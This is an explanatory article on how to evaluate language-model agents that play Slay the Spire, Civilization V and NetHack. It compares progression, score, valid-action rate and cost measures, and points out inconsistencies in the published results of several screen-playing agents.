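# Evaluating language-model agents in long strategy and roguelike games by progression, score, valid actions and cost

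## What is measured when a language model plays a long game

Researchers test language models on long turn-based games. Slay the Spire is a card game in which the player fights up a tower. NetHack is a text-based dungeon game from the 1980s, and in Civilization the player builds an empire over several hundred turns. A complete game of any of these takes hundreds or thousands of decisions, and a bad decision may not hurt the player until much later. Evaluators can record how far the model gets, how many points it scores, what share of its attempted moves take effect and how much the play costs. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so readers need to know what each one counts.

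### How a model plays

A language model takes in text, and often images, but produces only text, so it needs other software to operate a game. Researchers call this software the *harness*. The harness sends the model an observation of the game, the model replies with a proposed action, and the harness tries that action in the game. The resulting position becomes the next observation, and the cycle repeats. The model and the harness together make up the *agent*.

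*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a test suite of six game environments, uses a plain version of this loop. The opening prompt explains the rules and lists the available actions with a short description of each. The model then receives its recent history, up to 16 observations, as a chat in which the game's observations are user messages and the model's past actions are assistant messages. Each observation is a short description such as "a wall 5 steps ahead", and for NetHack the harness adds a map drawn in keyboard characters. If the model proposes an action that does not exist, the harness reports the error to the model, makes a default move instead (such as doing nothing or stepping north) and logs the error, so the evaluator can count invalid actions afterwards.

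Harnesses differ a good deal in how much of the work they do for the agent. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of video games from several genres, reduces Slay the Spire to four text commands: PLAY a card, END the turn, CHOOSE a card as a reward or SKIP the reward. The agent in *SAG-Agent* (Tang, Long and colleagues, 2025) gets only a screenshot and acts with the mouse and keyboard, as a person would. It can choose the right card and still miss it with the mouse, which can't happen to an agent that uses text commands.

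### Roguelikes and 4X games

*Roguelikes* are named after Rogue, a 1980 dungeon game. Each new game has randomly generated levels, and a player whose character dies must start again with a new character in a new dungeon. NetHack is a traditional roguelike. Slay the Spire keeps the random levels and permanent death but replaces the dungeon with a three-act tower and the sword fights with card play.

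*4X* stands for explore, expand, exploit and exterminate. The player scouts a map, founds settlements, gathers resources and fights or outlasts rival powers, usually while working through a large tree of technologies. Civilization is the best-known 4X series, and a player can win it by conquest, technology or diplomacy.

These games advance only when the player acts, which suits language models because they may need many seconds for a single decision. Tang and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing Slay the Spire and Civilization V. Real-time games need a workaround. When an enthusiast had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play the 3D puzzle game Portal, the game froze whenever the model needed time to choose its next action, according to Notebookcheck. About two hours of active play took almost 24 hours, tbreak reported.

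These games are also useful because they are long. Paglieri and colleagues observed in 2024 that existing tests of agents involved at most a few dozen rounds of interaction, whereas they estimated that a complete game of NetHack takes 10,000 to 100,000 turns. The levels are random, so an agent cannot get through by replaying a memorised solution. Playing the games can also reveal an agent's failure to act on what it knows, which question-and-answer tests miss. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, although it correctly described rotten food as very dangerous when asked.

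A computer game derives its random content from a starting value, the *seed*. According to *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026), that game generates its streams of random numbers from a string of ten characters, drawn from an alphabet of 34. About two quadrillion such strings are possible. Two agents that start from the same string face the same random streams, which removes one source of luck from the comparison. A single seed may happen to suit one agent, however, so evaluators use several. *BALROG*, a summary of that test by the research institute Epoch AI, lists 5 to 25 runs per task, with different seeds.

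### Steps, turns and runs

A *step* is one decision the agent sends to the game. A *turn* is one round of game time. A *run* is one play of the game from a starting state until defeat, victory or a limit the evaluator sets. Tang and colleagues, for example, end a run at defeat or after 500 steps.

The number of steps in a game can differ greatly from the number of turns. A player in Slay the Spire who plays three cards and then ends the turn has taken four steps and one turn. Late in a game of Civilization, a single turn may take dozens of steps because every city and unit needs orders. In NetHack, by contrast, one command to search or to walk to a distant staircase may use up many turns. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes a winning game of 37,140 turns, but we cannot tell from that figure alone how many decisions the agent made.

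Studies also count steps differently. The agent of Tang and colleagues stores short sequences of operations as skills. One skill, which chooses a city's production and orders a monument, consists of two clicks, so it counts as two steps if the evaluator counts clicks and one if the evaluator counts skills. Under a limit of 500 steps, counting skills lets the agent play much longer, and it also changes any figure given "per step".

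### Four measures, and why not simply count wins

For a long time, win rate, the most obvious measure of a player, was almost useless for comparing language models in long games because they did not win. The best model that Paglieri and colleagues tested on NetHack averaged 1.5 percent progress through the game. The first recorded NetHack win by a language-model agent, so far as Kenny could establish, came on 21 September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra succeeded on its third attempt. Before then, an agent that died immediately and one that descended many levels would both have had a win rate of zero.

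Small samples make win rate even less informative. An agent that wins 5 percent of its games has about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) of losing ten in a row, so ten runs will usually fail to distinguish it from an agent that never wins. Where wins are rare, evaluators need a finer measure. Win rate becomes useful once wins are common enough to count, as they now are in Slay the Spire. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reports that leading models win more than 90 percent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 percent at the hardest.

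*Progression* is how far into the game the agent gets.

progression = greatest depth reached during the run

The unit of depth depends on the game, such as floors cleared in Slay the Spire, dungeon levels in NetHack or turns survived in Civilization. Evaluators can compare games by dividing depth by the game's full length and multiplying by 100. Paglieri and colleagues scored all their games from 0 to 100, though they had to build a more elaborate formula for NetHack.

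The *official score* is the number of points that the game itself awards.

official score = sum of all points awarded under the game's own rules

A game's own score takes the evaluator no effort to produce and allows comparison with human players. But the game's designers chose what to reward, and a roguelike may give points for treasure or speed as well as depth. Paglieri and colleagues do not use NetHack's score because it does not adequately reflect a player's progress. Some studies use another count instead, such as the number of technologies unlocked, which Tang and colleagues report for Civilization V.

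The *valid-action rate* concerns the moves themselves.

valid-action rate = 100 × valid actions ÷ proposed actions

An action has no effect when an agent tries to play a card without enough resources or clicks on an empty part of the screen. Tang and colleagues call their version of the valid-action rate the execution-responsive rate (ERR). Such a rate depends heavily on whether "valid" means that the game accepts the action, that the screen changes or that the position in the game changes.

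*Cost per 100 steps* puts a price on the play.

cost per 100 steps = 100 × total price of the tokens used ÷ number of steps

The division makes runs of unequal length comparable, since an agent that dies after 40 steps will have a low total cost even if it was wasteful. Other denominators are possible and give different rankings. Efficiency can also be measured in actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of the model's results on a set of interactive puzzles, counts both actions and dollars because it treats dollars as a measure of computation and actions as a measure of how much experience of the environment the agent needed.

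### What a token costs

Providers charge for language models by the *token*, a unit of text of about a short word. They distinguish between *input* tokens, which the harness sends to the model, and *output* tokens, which the model produces, including any reasoning before the move. *Cached input* is the part of a request that repeats the beginning of an earlier request. The provider has kept the processed form of that text and charges much less for it. OpenAI gives the formula:

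cost = (input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

with "input tokens" here meaning the uncached ones, and prices per million tokens. For GPT-6 Astra the prices are $10 for input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, costs $8, $0.20 and $40. There can be further charges: OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists separate rates for writing text into the cache, from $12.50 per million tokens for Astra.

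The cached price matters in a long game because a model does not remember previous steps, so the harness has to resend the history each time. Suppose each step adds 500 tokens to the history and the harness keeps all of it. The tenth step then sends 5,000 tokens, the five-hundredth sends 250,000, and all 500 steps together send 62.6 million. At Astra's full input price, this would cost $626. If the model reads everything except the newest 500 tokens from the cache, the same input costs about $65, before output and cache-writing charges. *TextQuests*, a test on text adventures by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, keeps the whole history for up to 500 steps and reports that caching makes this feasible. The 16-observation window in *BALROG* avoids this growth, but the agent cannot see anything older.

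Two agents that use the same model can differ greatly in cost. OpenAI notes that a higher reasoning effort can increase the number of tokens used without changing the price per token. Token counts alone are also inadequate for comparing different models. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), a study of board games, points out that equal token counts do not represent equal computation, and it reports dollars and tokens separately. Reporting both is sensible, if only because prices change. The input price of Anthropic's Fable model fell from $10 to $8 between versions 5.1 and 5.2, and a table in dollars alone would make this price cut look like an improvement in the agent's efficiency.

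### An invented run of 200 steps

Suppose an agent plays Slay the Spire by mouse, proposing one action per step. It clears 12 floors, collects 75 points and dies on the next floor at step 200. Of its 200 actions, 180 change the screen and 20 do nothing. Each step uses an average of 1,000 new input tokens, 9,000 cached input tokens and 200 output tokens.

The run's progression is 12 floors, its official score is 75, and its valid-action rate is 180 ÷ 200, or 90 percent. At Astra's prices, it used $2.00 of new input (200,000 tokens), $1.80 of cached input (1.8 million tokens) and $2.00 of output (40,000 tokens). The total cost, excluding charges for writing to the cache, is $5.80, or $2.90 per 100 steps.

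If the agent makes the same decisions on the same seed but also opens and closes a menu 50 times along the way, it adds 100 clicks that change the screen without affecting the game. Without a step limit, it still has time for everything it did before. With a limit of 200 steps, the menu clicks use up half of them, so the agent gets through only the first 100 of its game decisions. In this example, those decisions bring it 7 floors and 40 points, and 90 of the 100 actions are valid.

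| Run | Steps | Floors | Score | Valid-action rate | Cost of run | Cost per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without menu clicks | 200 | 12 | 75 | 90% | $5.80 | $2.90 |
| With menu clicks, no limit | 300 | 12 | 75 | 93.3% | $8.70 | $2.90 |
| With menu clicks, limit of 200 | 200 | 7 | 40 | 95% | $5.80 | $2.90 |

The valid-action rate rises in both cases and is highest in the run that makes the least progress. If an action counts only when it changes the position in the game, the rate instead falls to 60 percent without a step limit and 45 percent with one. The clicks lower progression and score only under a step limit, when they use up steps the agent needs to advance. Cost per 100 steps does not change, although the agent without a limit spends 50 percent more to reach the same floor.

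An agent that wastes a third of its steps on menu clicks might have a lower cost per 100 steps than one that wastes none, because a menu click takes little thought. If a click needs 100 output tokens and a real decision needs 200, the run of 300 steps costs $8.20, or $2.73 per 100 steps.

An agent can have a high valid-action rate and still make little progress. *Evolving Pixel-Based Game Agent* (2026) reports that UI-TARS-1.5, a model built to operate computer screens, had a valid-action rate of 92 percent in Civilization V but survived for only 11 turns.

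## Slay the Spire and Civilization V played from the screen

Overlapping groups of researchers published the Bottom-Up Agent, SAG-Agent and EPGA between May 2025 and November 2026. All three agents play Slay the Spire and Civilization V by looking at the screen and operating the mouse. Jiawei Du of A*STAR, a Singapore research agency, is an author of all three studies. Each study reports progression, score, valid-action rate and cost for its own agent and for a few ordinary language models. In several rows of the results, a good result on one measure accompanies a poor result on another.

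### The set-up

In *Evolving Pixel-Based Game Agent* (EPGA), the agent receives a screenshot and responds with an operation such as a click or a drag. It has no access to the game's internal data, whereas *AgenticSTS* (2026), a test on the sequel to Slay the Spire, uses text records. EPGA's agents play Slay the Spire as the Ironclad at Ascension 0, the easiest setting. They play Civilization V as Russia under Catherine, on a standard-sized Earth map at Prince, a middle difficulty.

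Controlling the mouse is a large part of the difficulty. According to the Bottom-Up Agent paper, ordinary models could interpret the screen but could not carry out two or three precise operations in a row, such as dragging a card onto a particular monster. Even UI-TARS-1.5, which was built to operate screens, sometimes described the right next move but gave coordinates that missed the target.

The Bottom-Up study ran each agent three times per game, with a limit of 1,000 steps. The SAG-Agent study also used three runs but stopped them at 500 steps. The EPGA study reports five runs and gives no step limit. The studies probably used so few runs because each one is slow. SAG-Agent needed about 158 seconds per step in Slay the Spire, so a run that ended in defeat at step 210 would have taken about nine hours.

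The baseline models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and UI-TARS-1.5, each play in two conditions. With *zero priors*, the model gets no description of the game or its goals, and in the Bottom-Up study it does not get the game's name either. *With priors*, the model gets help, which the studies describe differently. The Bottom-Up developers wrote a summary of the rules, objectives and controls. The EPGA study describes a list of objects and what they do, with 59 entries for Slay the Spire and 46 for Civilization V.

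### How the three agents learn

The Bottom-Up Agent starts with an empty library of skills. An image-segmentation model marks the parts of the screen that might respond to a click, and the agent tries operations on them, first one at a time and then in longer sequences. If a sequence visibly changes the screen, the agent keeps it as a skill and GPT-4o writes a short description of it. On later screens GPT-4o picks out the skills that seem to fit, and a tree search chooses among them, mostly favouring skills that have worked before but sometimes trying ones it has rarely tried. The agent drops skills that keep doing badly. A skill is a fixed recording of operations, so the agent cannot adapt it to a button that has moved or a new card.

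SAG-Agent adds a map of past screens. Tang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-Driven Exploration for Efficient API-Free AI Agents*, first called it KG-Agent. They convert each screenshot into a list of numbers and store it as a node in a graph. Nearly identical screens share a node, and a link joins screens that are merely similar. When the agent meets a screen, it looks up the skills that worked on the linked screens and picks one with a probability proportional to its weight:

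weight = sigmoid(0.7 × screen change + 0.3 × fitness ÷ (fitness + 5))

Here, screen change is the proportion by which the skill altered the image, fitness reflects how well the skill has worked before, and the sigmoid function converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The agent also rewards a skill for leading to a screen the agent has never seen, or to one where many good skills are available, so a preparatory move can earn credit before it produces a benefit.

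Throughout the game, EPGA looks for new objects to click. GPT-4o proposes an object and its position, and the agent clicks there. If the screen changes by more than 8 percent, GPT-4o checks that it identified the object correctly and that the agent has not already stored it. The agent then builds actions from the stored objects. After each action, GPT-4o judges whether the result matched the action's description and whether it advanced the game. The agent keeps a running summary of the game's phases and is more likely to repeat actions that led to a new phase.

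### What the studies count

All three studies report floors cleared and the game's own points for Slay the Spire, and turns and technologies for Civilization V. Civilization V's official score, which also reflects factors such as population and territory, does not appear in any of the tables. The Bottom-Up study reports the cost of a whole run, while the later two report the cost per 100 steps.

ERR, the studies' name for their valid-action rate, has had three definitions:

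- In the Bottom-Up study, it is the percentage of skill invocations that lead to observable changes in the game state.
- In the SAG-Agent study, it is the percentage of predicted actions that lead to valid state transitions.
- In the EPGA study, it is the percentage of predicted actions that yield meaningful state transitions.

The test seems to have changed little across the three studies, even though "meaningful" sounds stricter than "observable". The Bottom-Up Agent's ERR in Slay the Spire is 98.6 percent in the first study, 99 percent in the second and 98 percent in the third. In Civilization V it is 92 percent in all three.

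These are the rows for both games in *Evolving Pixel-Based Game Agent*, without the cost columns:

| Agent | Priors | Floors | Score | ERR, Slay the Spire | Turns | Technologies | ERR, Civilization V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 1.00 | 5.00 | 72% | 6.33 | 0.00 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | given | 8.33 | 48.73 | 49% | 14.67 | 1.00 | 57% |
| Claude 3.7 | none | 1.00 | 5.00 | 28% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 15% |
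| Claude 3.7 | given | 1.00 | 5.00 | 79% | 19.33 | 3.33 | 92% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | none | 1.00 | 5.00 | 82% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 63% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | given | 1.00 | 5.00 | 54% | 11.33 | 1.33 | 92% |
| Bottom-Up Agent | labels differ | 14.33 | 91.33 | 98% | 59.67 | 8.66 | 92% |
| SAG-Agent | labels differ | 15.67 | 104.00 | 98% | 107.33 | 13.33 | 93% |
| EPGA | none | 16.00 | 109.00 | 98.73% | 113.33 | 15.33 | 94.31% |

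### Floors and score in Slay the Spire

The floor and score columns put the agents in the same order, which may look like two pieces of evidence for the same ranking. The scoring rule shows why it is closer to one. According to the Slay the Spire Wiki, a player gets 5 points for each floor reached, 2 for each fight won, 10 for each elite (a tougher kind of enemy) beaten in the first act, and 50 for the first boss. There are also bonuses for special feats. Leaving those aside, a run that ends before the first boss is beaten scores

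score = 5 × floors + 2 × fights won + 10 × elites beaten

In the Bottom-Up study, GPT-4o with priors got through 8 floors and scored 46. The floors account for 40 of those points, and three fights would account for the other 6. Among the agents in the table above that got past the first floor, floors account for 73 to 86 percent of each agent's score.

The remaining points depend partly on the route. When Tang and colleagues varied the settings of SAG-Agent, three versions all reached 16 floors but scored 98, 102 and 112. One extra elite and two extra fights would account for the 14-point difference between the lowest and highest scores. A player can often choose a path with more or fewer elites, so a higher score at the same depth may only mean a riskier path. *Orak* avoids the duplication by basing its Slay the Spire score on the highest floor cleared.

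The rule still helps in interpreting the floor counts. An agent with one floor and 5 points has no points left for a fight. All the agents listed in the table as having "cleared" one floor therefore reached it without winning a fight, and their count would be more accurately recorded as zero.

The best agents, EPGA and SAG-Agent, evidently reached the first boss and lost. Each act has 15 floors plus a boss, according to *map and nodes*, a set of notes on the game's design, and a player must beat the boss to enter the next act. An agent that reached floor 16 and beat the boss would have at least 130 points, but EPGA averages 109 and SAG-Agent 104. Neither agent reached the second of the game's three acts, and the difference between 15.67 and 16.00 floors could come from a single run that ended one floor earlier.

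Comparing the columns can also expose mistakes. The EPGA study reports 16.00 ± 0.67 floors. If the average is exactly 16 and the runs vary, at least one run must have passed floor 16 and so beaten the boss. That run would have scored at least 135 points, which is incompatible with the reported average of 109 and spread of 3.2. The Bottom-Up study reports 5 floors and 22 points for one version of the agent, although five floors alone are worth 25 points. These inconsistencies may come from differences in how the researchers counted floors or from simple errors, but readers cannot tell without logs of the individual runs.

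### Why a high ERR can go with little progress

When GPT-4o received priors in Slay the Spire, its ERR fell from 72 to 49 percent, but its progression rose from 1 floor to 8.33. Most likely it had started to attempt harder actions. Without priors, it found things on the screen that responded to clicks but won no fights. Once it knew how the game worked, it could try to drag cards onto enemies, and many of those drags would miss. A missed drag in a turn-based game only uses up a step, so GPT-4o could fail about half the time and still win fights.

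By contrast, priors raised Claude 3.7's ERR in Slay the Spire from 28 to 79 percent, but it still did not win a fight. It had learned which parts of the screen respond, but many responses are useless. For example, picking up a card and putting it back changes the screen twice and achieves nothing. Without priors, UI-TARS-1.5 had the highest ERR of any model, 82 percent, but got no further than the others.

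Civilization V gives the clearest comparison because four agents have nearly the same ERR, at 92 or 93 percent, but lasted for different numbers of turns. UI-TARS-1.5 with priors lasted 11 turns, Claude 3.7 with priors 19, the Bottom-Up Agent 60 and SAG-Agent 107. The EPGA paper cites the UI-TARS-1.5 result as a failure to turn actions into strategic outcomes. The game's crowded interface probably contributes, because a badly aimed click will often select a tile or open a panel.

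EPGA's record of its actions in Civilization V shows how this can happen even to a strong agent. The study lists the ten groups of actions that the agent explored most often, which total 177 explorations. Three of the groups consist of browsing the Civilopedia, the game's built-in encyclopedia, and account for 60 explorations. The two groups for advancing the turn account for 29, and giving orders to units accounts for 15. Each new Civilopedia page changes the screen, so a test of visible change counts it as a success, like the menu clicks in the invented run of 200 steps. An agent that starts without any knowledge may well learn something from these pages, however.

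The opposite error affects quiet moves. EPGA's settings include a screen-change threshold of 0.015 for deciding whether an action has worked. Tang and colleagues published the screen change for four useful skills of SAG-Agent:

| Skill | Game | Screen change |
|---|---|---|
| Advance Turn | Civilization V | 0.00 |
| Move Worker | Civilization V | 0.012 |
| Attack and Select Strategy | Slay the Spire | 0.011 |
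| Ironclad Strike Sequence | Slay the Spire | 0.015 |

With EPGA's threshold, the first three would count as failures and the last would be borderline. This is only an illustration, because the two programs may calculate screen change differently. Still, players must end turns to play Civilization, and here that action barely changed the screen.

SAG-Agent is meant to correct this bias, and its rewards give "Advance Turn" a high value, but its skill weights still favor skills that change more of the screen. In the formula above, a skill that changes nothing on the screen cannot have a weight above 0.574, however often it has succeeded, while a skill that redraws the whole screen starts at 0.668 before it has succeeded at all. The highest weight that Tang and colleagues report is 0.678, for "Adopt Policy Action". To get that weight, the skill must have changed more than 63 percent of the screen,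 as expected if it opens or closes a large menu.

The choice between counting clicks and counting skills affects ERR as well as the number of steps. The Bottom-Up definition counts a whole skill as a success if it leads to an observable change. If each click in the two-click skill that orders a monument has an independent 80 percent chance of changing the screen, counting clicks gives an ERR of 80 percent. Counting skills gives 96 percent (1 − 0.2²) if one change is enough, or 64 percent (0.8²) if both clicks must work. Comparisons between an agent that uses skills and a model that chooses single clicks are unreliable unless both are scored in the same unit.

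The agents that learn skills also have a built-in advantage on ERR, which measures how often their sequences change the screen. The Bottom-Up Agent keeps a sequence only if it visibly changes the screen, so a high ERR is expected and shows that this filter works. When the developers switched off the filter, ERR fell from 93.1 to 89.3 percent and progression fell from 6 floors to 5.

EPGA already includes a check that could be developed into a better measure than ERR. After an action, GPT-4o judges separately whether the action did what its description said and whether it brought measurable progress. The prompt requires a "no" on progress for hovering, previewing or selecting something without effect. The share of actions judged to bring progress would exclude much of the aimless clicking that ERR accepts. Because this measure would depend on GPT-4o's judgment of two screenshots, someone would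 have to check a sample by hand.

### Removing parts of the agents

An *ablation* removes one component of a system to see what it contributes. Here the comparison is cleaner than between different models, because the model and most of the harness stay the same. EPGA's results in Slay the Spire are:

| Component removed | Floors | Score | ERR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 109 | 98.7% |
| Object discovery | 6 | 36 | 94.4% |
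| Process tracking | 13 | 91 | 91.0% |
| Preference for key actions | 10 | 67 | 77.3% |
| Memory | 1 | 5 | 48.5% |
| Action update | 1 | 5 | 45.7% |

Without object discovery, the agent has the second-highest ERR in the table but clears fewer floors than two versions with lower ERRs. This version had a fixed set of 30 basic objects. It used those reliably, which kept its ERR high, but it could not learn to use the new cards and potions that appear later in the game. The version without a preference for key actions wasted many more of its actions but cleared four more floors.

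SAG-Agent's 100-step runs of Civilization V show the same thing. Removing the reward for reaching promising screens lowered its ERR only from 89 to 87 percent, but cut its turns from 65 to 39 and its technologies from 10 to 4. That reward is meant to encourage moves that help later, and ERR barely reflects whether the agent makes them. Removing the novelty reward as well lowered ERR to 79 percent, but the agent played 35 turns, compared with 23 when only the novelty reward was removed.

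ERR does fall when an agent breaks down completely. It fell to 48.5 percent for EPGA without memory and to 64.5 percent for the Bottom-Up Agent without its tree search, and neither agent won a fight. A developer who sees such a drop has good reason to look for a fault. But no single ERR threshold indicates failure in every agent, because GPT-4o with priors reached the eighth floor with an ERR of 49 percent.

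### Turns and technologies in Civilization V

Turns survived is a less natural measure of progression than floors cleared, because a player has to win fights to climb the tower but can reach turn 100 in Civilization by ending turns and avoiding conquest. An agent that founds a city, gives as few orders as possible and keeps ending turns may survive a long time, especially if its neighbours are peaceful, and it will look better on this measure than an ambitious agent that starts a war and loses it.

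A step limit makes the problem more serious:

greatest possible number of turns = step limit ÷ average steps per turn

With a limit of 500 steps, an agent that uses two steps per turn can reach turn 250, while one that uses twenty can only reach turn 25. The second agent may be managing its cities and armies properly. Its turns also take more steps as its empire grows, so success reduces the number of turns it can reach.

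The published runs differ in pace. The Bottom-Up Agent survived 50 turns before a rival defeated it at step 232, or about 4.6 steps per turn. SAG-Agent played 65 turns in its first round of 100 steps, or about 1.5 steps per turn. Part of SAG-Agent's lead in turns could come from ending turns more quickly rather than from playing better. To tell the difference, readers would need to know at least how many steps each run took and whether it ended in defeat or by reaching its limit.

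SAG-Agent reached 113 and 115 turns in later rounds, again with 100 steps per round. If each round was a new game, some steps must have advanced the game by more than one turn. A skill that contains several clicks could do this.

The technology count helps somewhat, because an agent that does nothing will not research much. GPT-4o without priors played about 6 turns and researched nothing. But once a player has a city and has chosen a technology, research continues automatically each turn, and in the main table the agents that lasted more turns mostly have more technologies too. Technologies per turn is not a good replacement, since later technologies take more research. It would rank Claude 3.7 with priors, which lasted 19 turns, above SAG-Agent, which lasted 107.

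### Repeated rows, changing labels and old models

The three studies' results are not fully independent. The first version of the SAG-Agent table has seven baseline rows: the three models with and without priors, and the Bottom-Up Agent. Every floor, score, turn, technology and ERR figure in those rows matches the Bottom-Up table of May 2025 after rounding. However, the SAG-Agent study states a limit of 500 steps, while the earlier study allowed 1,000. The lower limit would not have affected the Bottom-Up Agent's published runs, which ended at steps 301 and 232, but it could affect the results of a weak model that kept clicking without dying.

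The figures for the two earlier agents also changed from paper to paper:

| Agent | Reported in | Floors | Score | Turns | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Up Agent | its own study | 13 | 81 | 50 | 8 |
| Bottom-Up Agent | SAG-Agent study, first version | 13 | 81 | 50 | 8 |
| Bottom-Up Agent | EPGA study | 14.33 | 91.33 | 59.67 | 8.66 |
| SAG-Agent | its own study, first version | 16 | 112 | 115 | 15 |
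| SAG-Agent | EPGA study | 15.67 | 104.00 | 107.33 | 13.33 |

EPGA reached 16 floors and 109 points in Slay the Spire, and 113.33 turns and 15.33 technologies in Civilization V. These results are better than the SAG-Agent results reported in the EPGA study, but not better than those in the first SAG-Agent table. The difference between 107.33 and 113.33 turns is small compared with the reported spreads of 6.55 and 9.75. With so few runs, the two agents are practically indistinguishable in both games.

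The number of runs is uncertain. The EPGA study reports that all its figures are averages of five runs, but its table contains 8.33 floors and 107.33 and 113.33 turns. The average of five whole numbers can only end in .0, .2, .4, .6 or .8. The decimals in the table would be consistent with averages of three runs.

The papers also disagree about which agents had priors. Tang and colleagues list the Bottom-Up Agent and SAG-Agent as working without priors, and the Bottom-Up developers stress that their agent starts from nothing. *Evolving Pixel-Based Game Agent* marks both agents as having priors and describes their object libraries as predefined. This matters because the EPGA study's main claim is that its agent beats the best agents with priors without having any itself. If SAG-Agent had no priors either, the table shows two similar agents with similar results.

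An agent described as having "zero priors" may still have played the game before. SAG-Agent keeps its memory between rounds, and with practice it went from 65 turns to 98, 113 and then 115. EPGA likewise found 47 valid actions in its first run, 124 by the second and 212 by the third. Evaluators can compare such an agent fairly with a language model that starts every run afresh only if they report how many earlier games the agent's memory contains.

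All of these results come from old models. EPGA appeared in November 2026, two months after GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, but it uses GPT-4o from May 2024 and takes Claude 3.7 from February 2025 as a baseline. Research on play from the screen was already using newer models by then. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026), which appeared in May, used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Reaching the first boss was also unimpressive compared with the results of other game-playing software. The program in *AlphaDefect* (2026), which combines a small neural network with tree search in a simulator of Slay the Spire, won 14 percent of complete games with the Ironclad at Ascension 0.

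## Cost per run, per 100 steps and per floor

The Bottom-Up study reports cost per run, while the two later studies report cost per 100 steps. The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. At Slay the Spire, the Bottom-Up Agent cost less than GPT-4o per run but more than twice as much per 100 steps.

### One comparison, three denominators

*Rethinking Agent Design* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a run by the Bottom-Up Agent cost $7.14, cleared 13 floors and ended in defeat at step 301. A run by GPT-4o with priors cost $9.80 and cleared 8 floors. The paper gives no step count for GPT-4o, but if it used all 1,000 steps allowed, the run cost $0.98 per 100 steps. Tang and colleagues list $1.01 per 100 steps for the same model and priors, which would put the run at about 970 steps, so the assumption is a good one. Dividing the other baseline costs by ten also comes close to Tang and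 colleagues' figures in nearly every case, so most of these models probably kept clicking until the limit.

| Agent | Steps | Floors | Cost per run | Cost per 100 steps | Cost per floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Up Agent | 301 | 13 | $7.14 | $2.37 | $0.55 |
| GPT-4o with priors | 1,000 (assumed) | 8 | $9.80 | $0.98 | $1.23 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 without priors | 1,000 (assumed) | 1 | $0.93 | $0.09 | $0.93 |

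Two identities link the columns:

cost per run = cost per 100 steps × steps ÷ 100

cost per floor = cost per 100 steps × steps per floor ÷ 100

The Bottom-Up Agent needed about 23 steps per floor, compared with 125 for GPT-4o. Each of its steps cost 2.4 times as much, but it used less than a fifth as many, so its cost per floor was less than half of GPT-4o's. Its steps cost more because it uses the model more at each one, for example to pick out suitable skills and to judge their effects. The difference is not due to token prices, since the Bottom-Up Agent also runs on GPT-4o.

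The step limit can also reverse the ranking. Tang and colleagues stopped their runs at 500 steps. With that limit, GPT-4o would spend $5.05 at $1.01 per 100 steps, less than the Bottom-Up Agent's $7.14. The Bottom-Up Agent's cost would not change, because it had died by step 301. If GPT-4o had cleared its eight floors by step 500, its cost per floor would fall to $0.63, still slightly above the Bottom-Up Agent's.

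### How an agent can look cheap

Cost per run is the figure to use for budgeting, but it is lower when the agent dies early. At the Bottom-Up Agent's rate, a run that ends at step 40 costs 95 cents. If the agent survives but gets stuck, every step up to the limit adds to the cost.

Cost per 100 steps helps estimate what a longer run would cost and spot a wasteful harness. But the figure can be misleading, because an agent can lower it by thinking less or by padding the run with cheap steps, such as the menu clicks in the invented run of 200 steps. When Du and colleagues removed the Bottom-Up Agent's tree search, its cost per 100 steps fell from $2.66 to $1.48, and it no longer won any fights. When Tang and colleagues switched off the two rewards that use GPT-4o to judge each skill's result in Civilization V, the cost per 100 steps fell from $3.00 to $2.10, and the agent's turns fell from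 65 to 14.

Bundling several actions into one step distorts the cost per step. If the evaluator counts the bundle as one step, the agent takes fewer steps and each looks expensive. If the evaluator counts every action in the bundle, the agent looks cheap because one model call produces several actions. Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?*, a test on the text adventure Zork I, sensibly counts a command that moves the character several times as that many actions, so an agent cannot stretch its action limit by combining moves.

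Cost per floor comes closest to measuring value for money, but it is undefined for an agent that makes no progress. UI-TARS-1.5 appears to beat GPT-4o on cost per floor in the table above only because the table counts a floor it reached without winning a fight as "cleared". Without that floor, its count is zero and it has no cost per floor. Claude 3.7 without priors likewise spent $10.08 in Civilization V without completing a turn.

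Floors also get harder, so an agent that dies after clearing three easy floors can have a lower cost per floor than one that reaches the boss. A better comparison is the cost of reaching the same floor, which evaluators can calculate if they record the running total each time the agent advances.

### Why later steps cost more

Two runs of the same agent can differ in cost per 100 steps just because one lasted longer. *AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in text adventures written by a language model. One agent, GPT-5 with its whole history in every request, finished a game called Mark in 192 steps, averaging 22,628 tokens per step. In a harder game, Remnant, it played all 500 steps and averaged 51,857. The second run was 2.6 times as long and used six times as many tokens in total. An agent that dies early never reaches the later steps, which use more tokens, so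 its cost looks low per 100 steps as well as per run. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing the same stretch of play, such as steps 1 to 100.

A harness can stop the growth by showing the model only recent steps. Zhang and colleagues varied how many steps GPT-5 could see in Remnant, whose main quest has 24 stages:

| Steps visible | Tokens per step | Stages completed | Tokens per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
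| 0 | 1,062 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1,492 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 2,363 | 1 | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 4,405 | 1 | 2.2 million |
| 20 | 6,818 | 1 | 3.4 million |
| All | 51,857 | 3 | 8.6 million |

The agent with a five-step memory appears to cost the least per stage. Only the agent with the full history got past the first stage, so the cost of the second stage is unknown for the others. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact stage counts deserve little weight.

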